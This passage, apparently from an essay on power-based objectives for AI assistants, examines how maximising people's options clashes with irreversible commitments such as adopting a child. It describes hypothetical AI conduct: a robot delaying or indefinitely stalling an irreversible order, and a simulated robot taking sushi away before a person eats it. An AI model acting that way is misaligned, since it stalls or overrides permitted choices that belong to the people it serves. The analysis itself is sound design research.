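One objection is that people value control mostly for what it gets them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine rewiring an interface so that every goal a person pursues produces the outcome meant for a different goal. An observer could still work out the goal from the outcome, so the mutual information between the two is unchanged, but the person never gets what they want. In random simulated environments, measures of influence and of goal attainment were correlated, but the same state scored highest on both only about half the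 time. This is a strong reason to measure whether people could attain their goals, but not yet a reason to infer which goal they have, because the measurement needs only a list of possible goals.

Commitments provide that reason. Someone who takes a vow or sells a house to start a business gives up options on purpose, like the family that decides to have a child. A promise is worth less if the person who made it can easily take it back. An assistant that counts options will tend to favor helping a couple book a trip over helping them adopt a child.

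Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Being able to make an irreversible choice is part of a person's power, so their robot has a reason to make that choice possible. It may delay carrying out an irreversible order, because the person can change their mind until it acts. But it eventually obeys, since a goal it would never let the person reach adds nothing to their power. The proof assumes the robot has committed in advance to act after a set number of confirmations. A robot that decided afresh each time might always choose to delay again. Even a limited delay can harm a couple hoping to have a child.

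Limits on power make this problem worse. If adopting a child takes a parent from eight options to four, it adds 1/8 to the sum in the first example. An AI under the limit on the total could not help with the adoption unless someone else gained enough to offset the parent's loss. A personal floor would forbid the help outright. Relative reachability can fail in the same way. When the starting state was used as the baseline, a simulated robot took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it, because eating is irreversible.

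A designer could let people waive their own floor. The assistant would then have to judge whether each waiver was genuine, and an employer or a domineering partner could pressure someone into giving one. Weighting goals by their probability makes waivers unnecessary, because an assistant that is confident a couple want a child gives little weight to the trips they will miss. But it would be just as willing to help someone sell their house if it was mistaken about what they wanted, and the seller could not easily get the house back.
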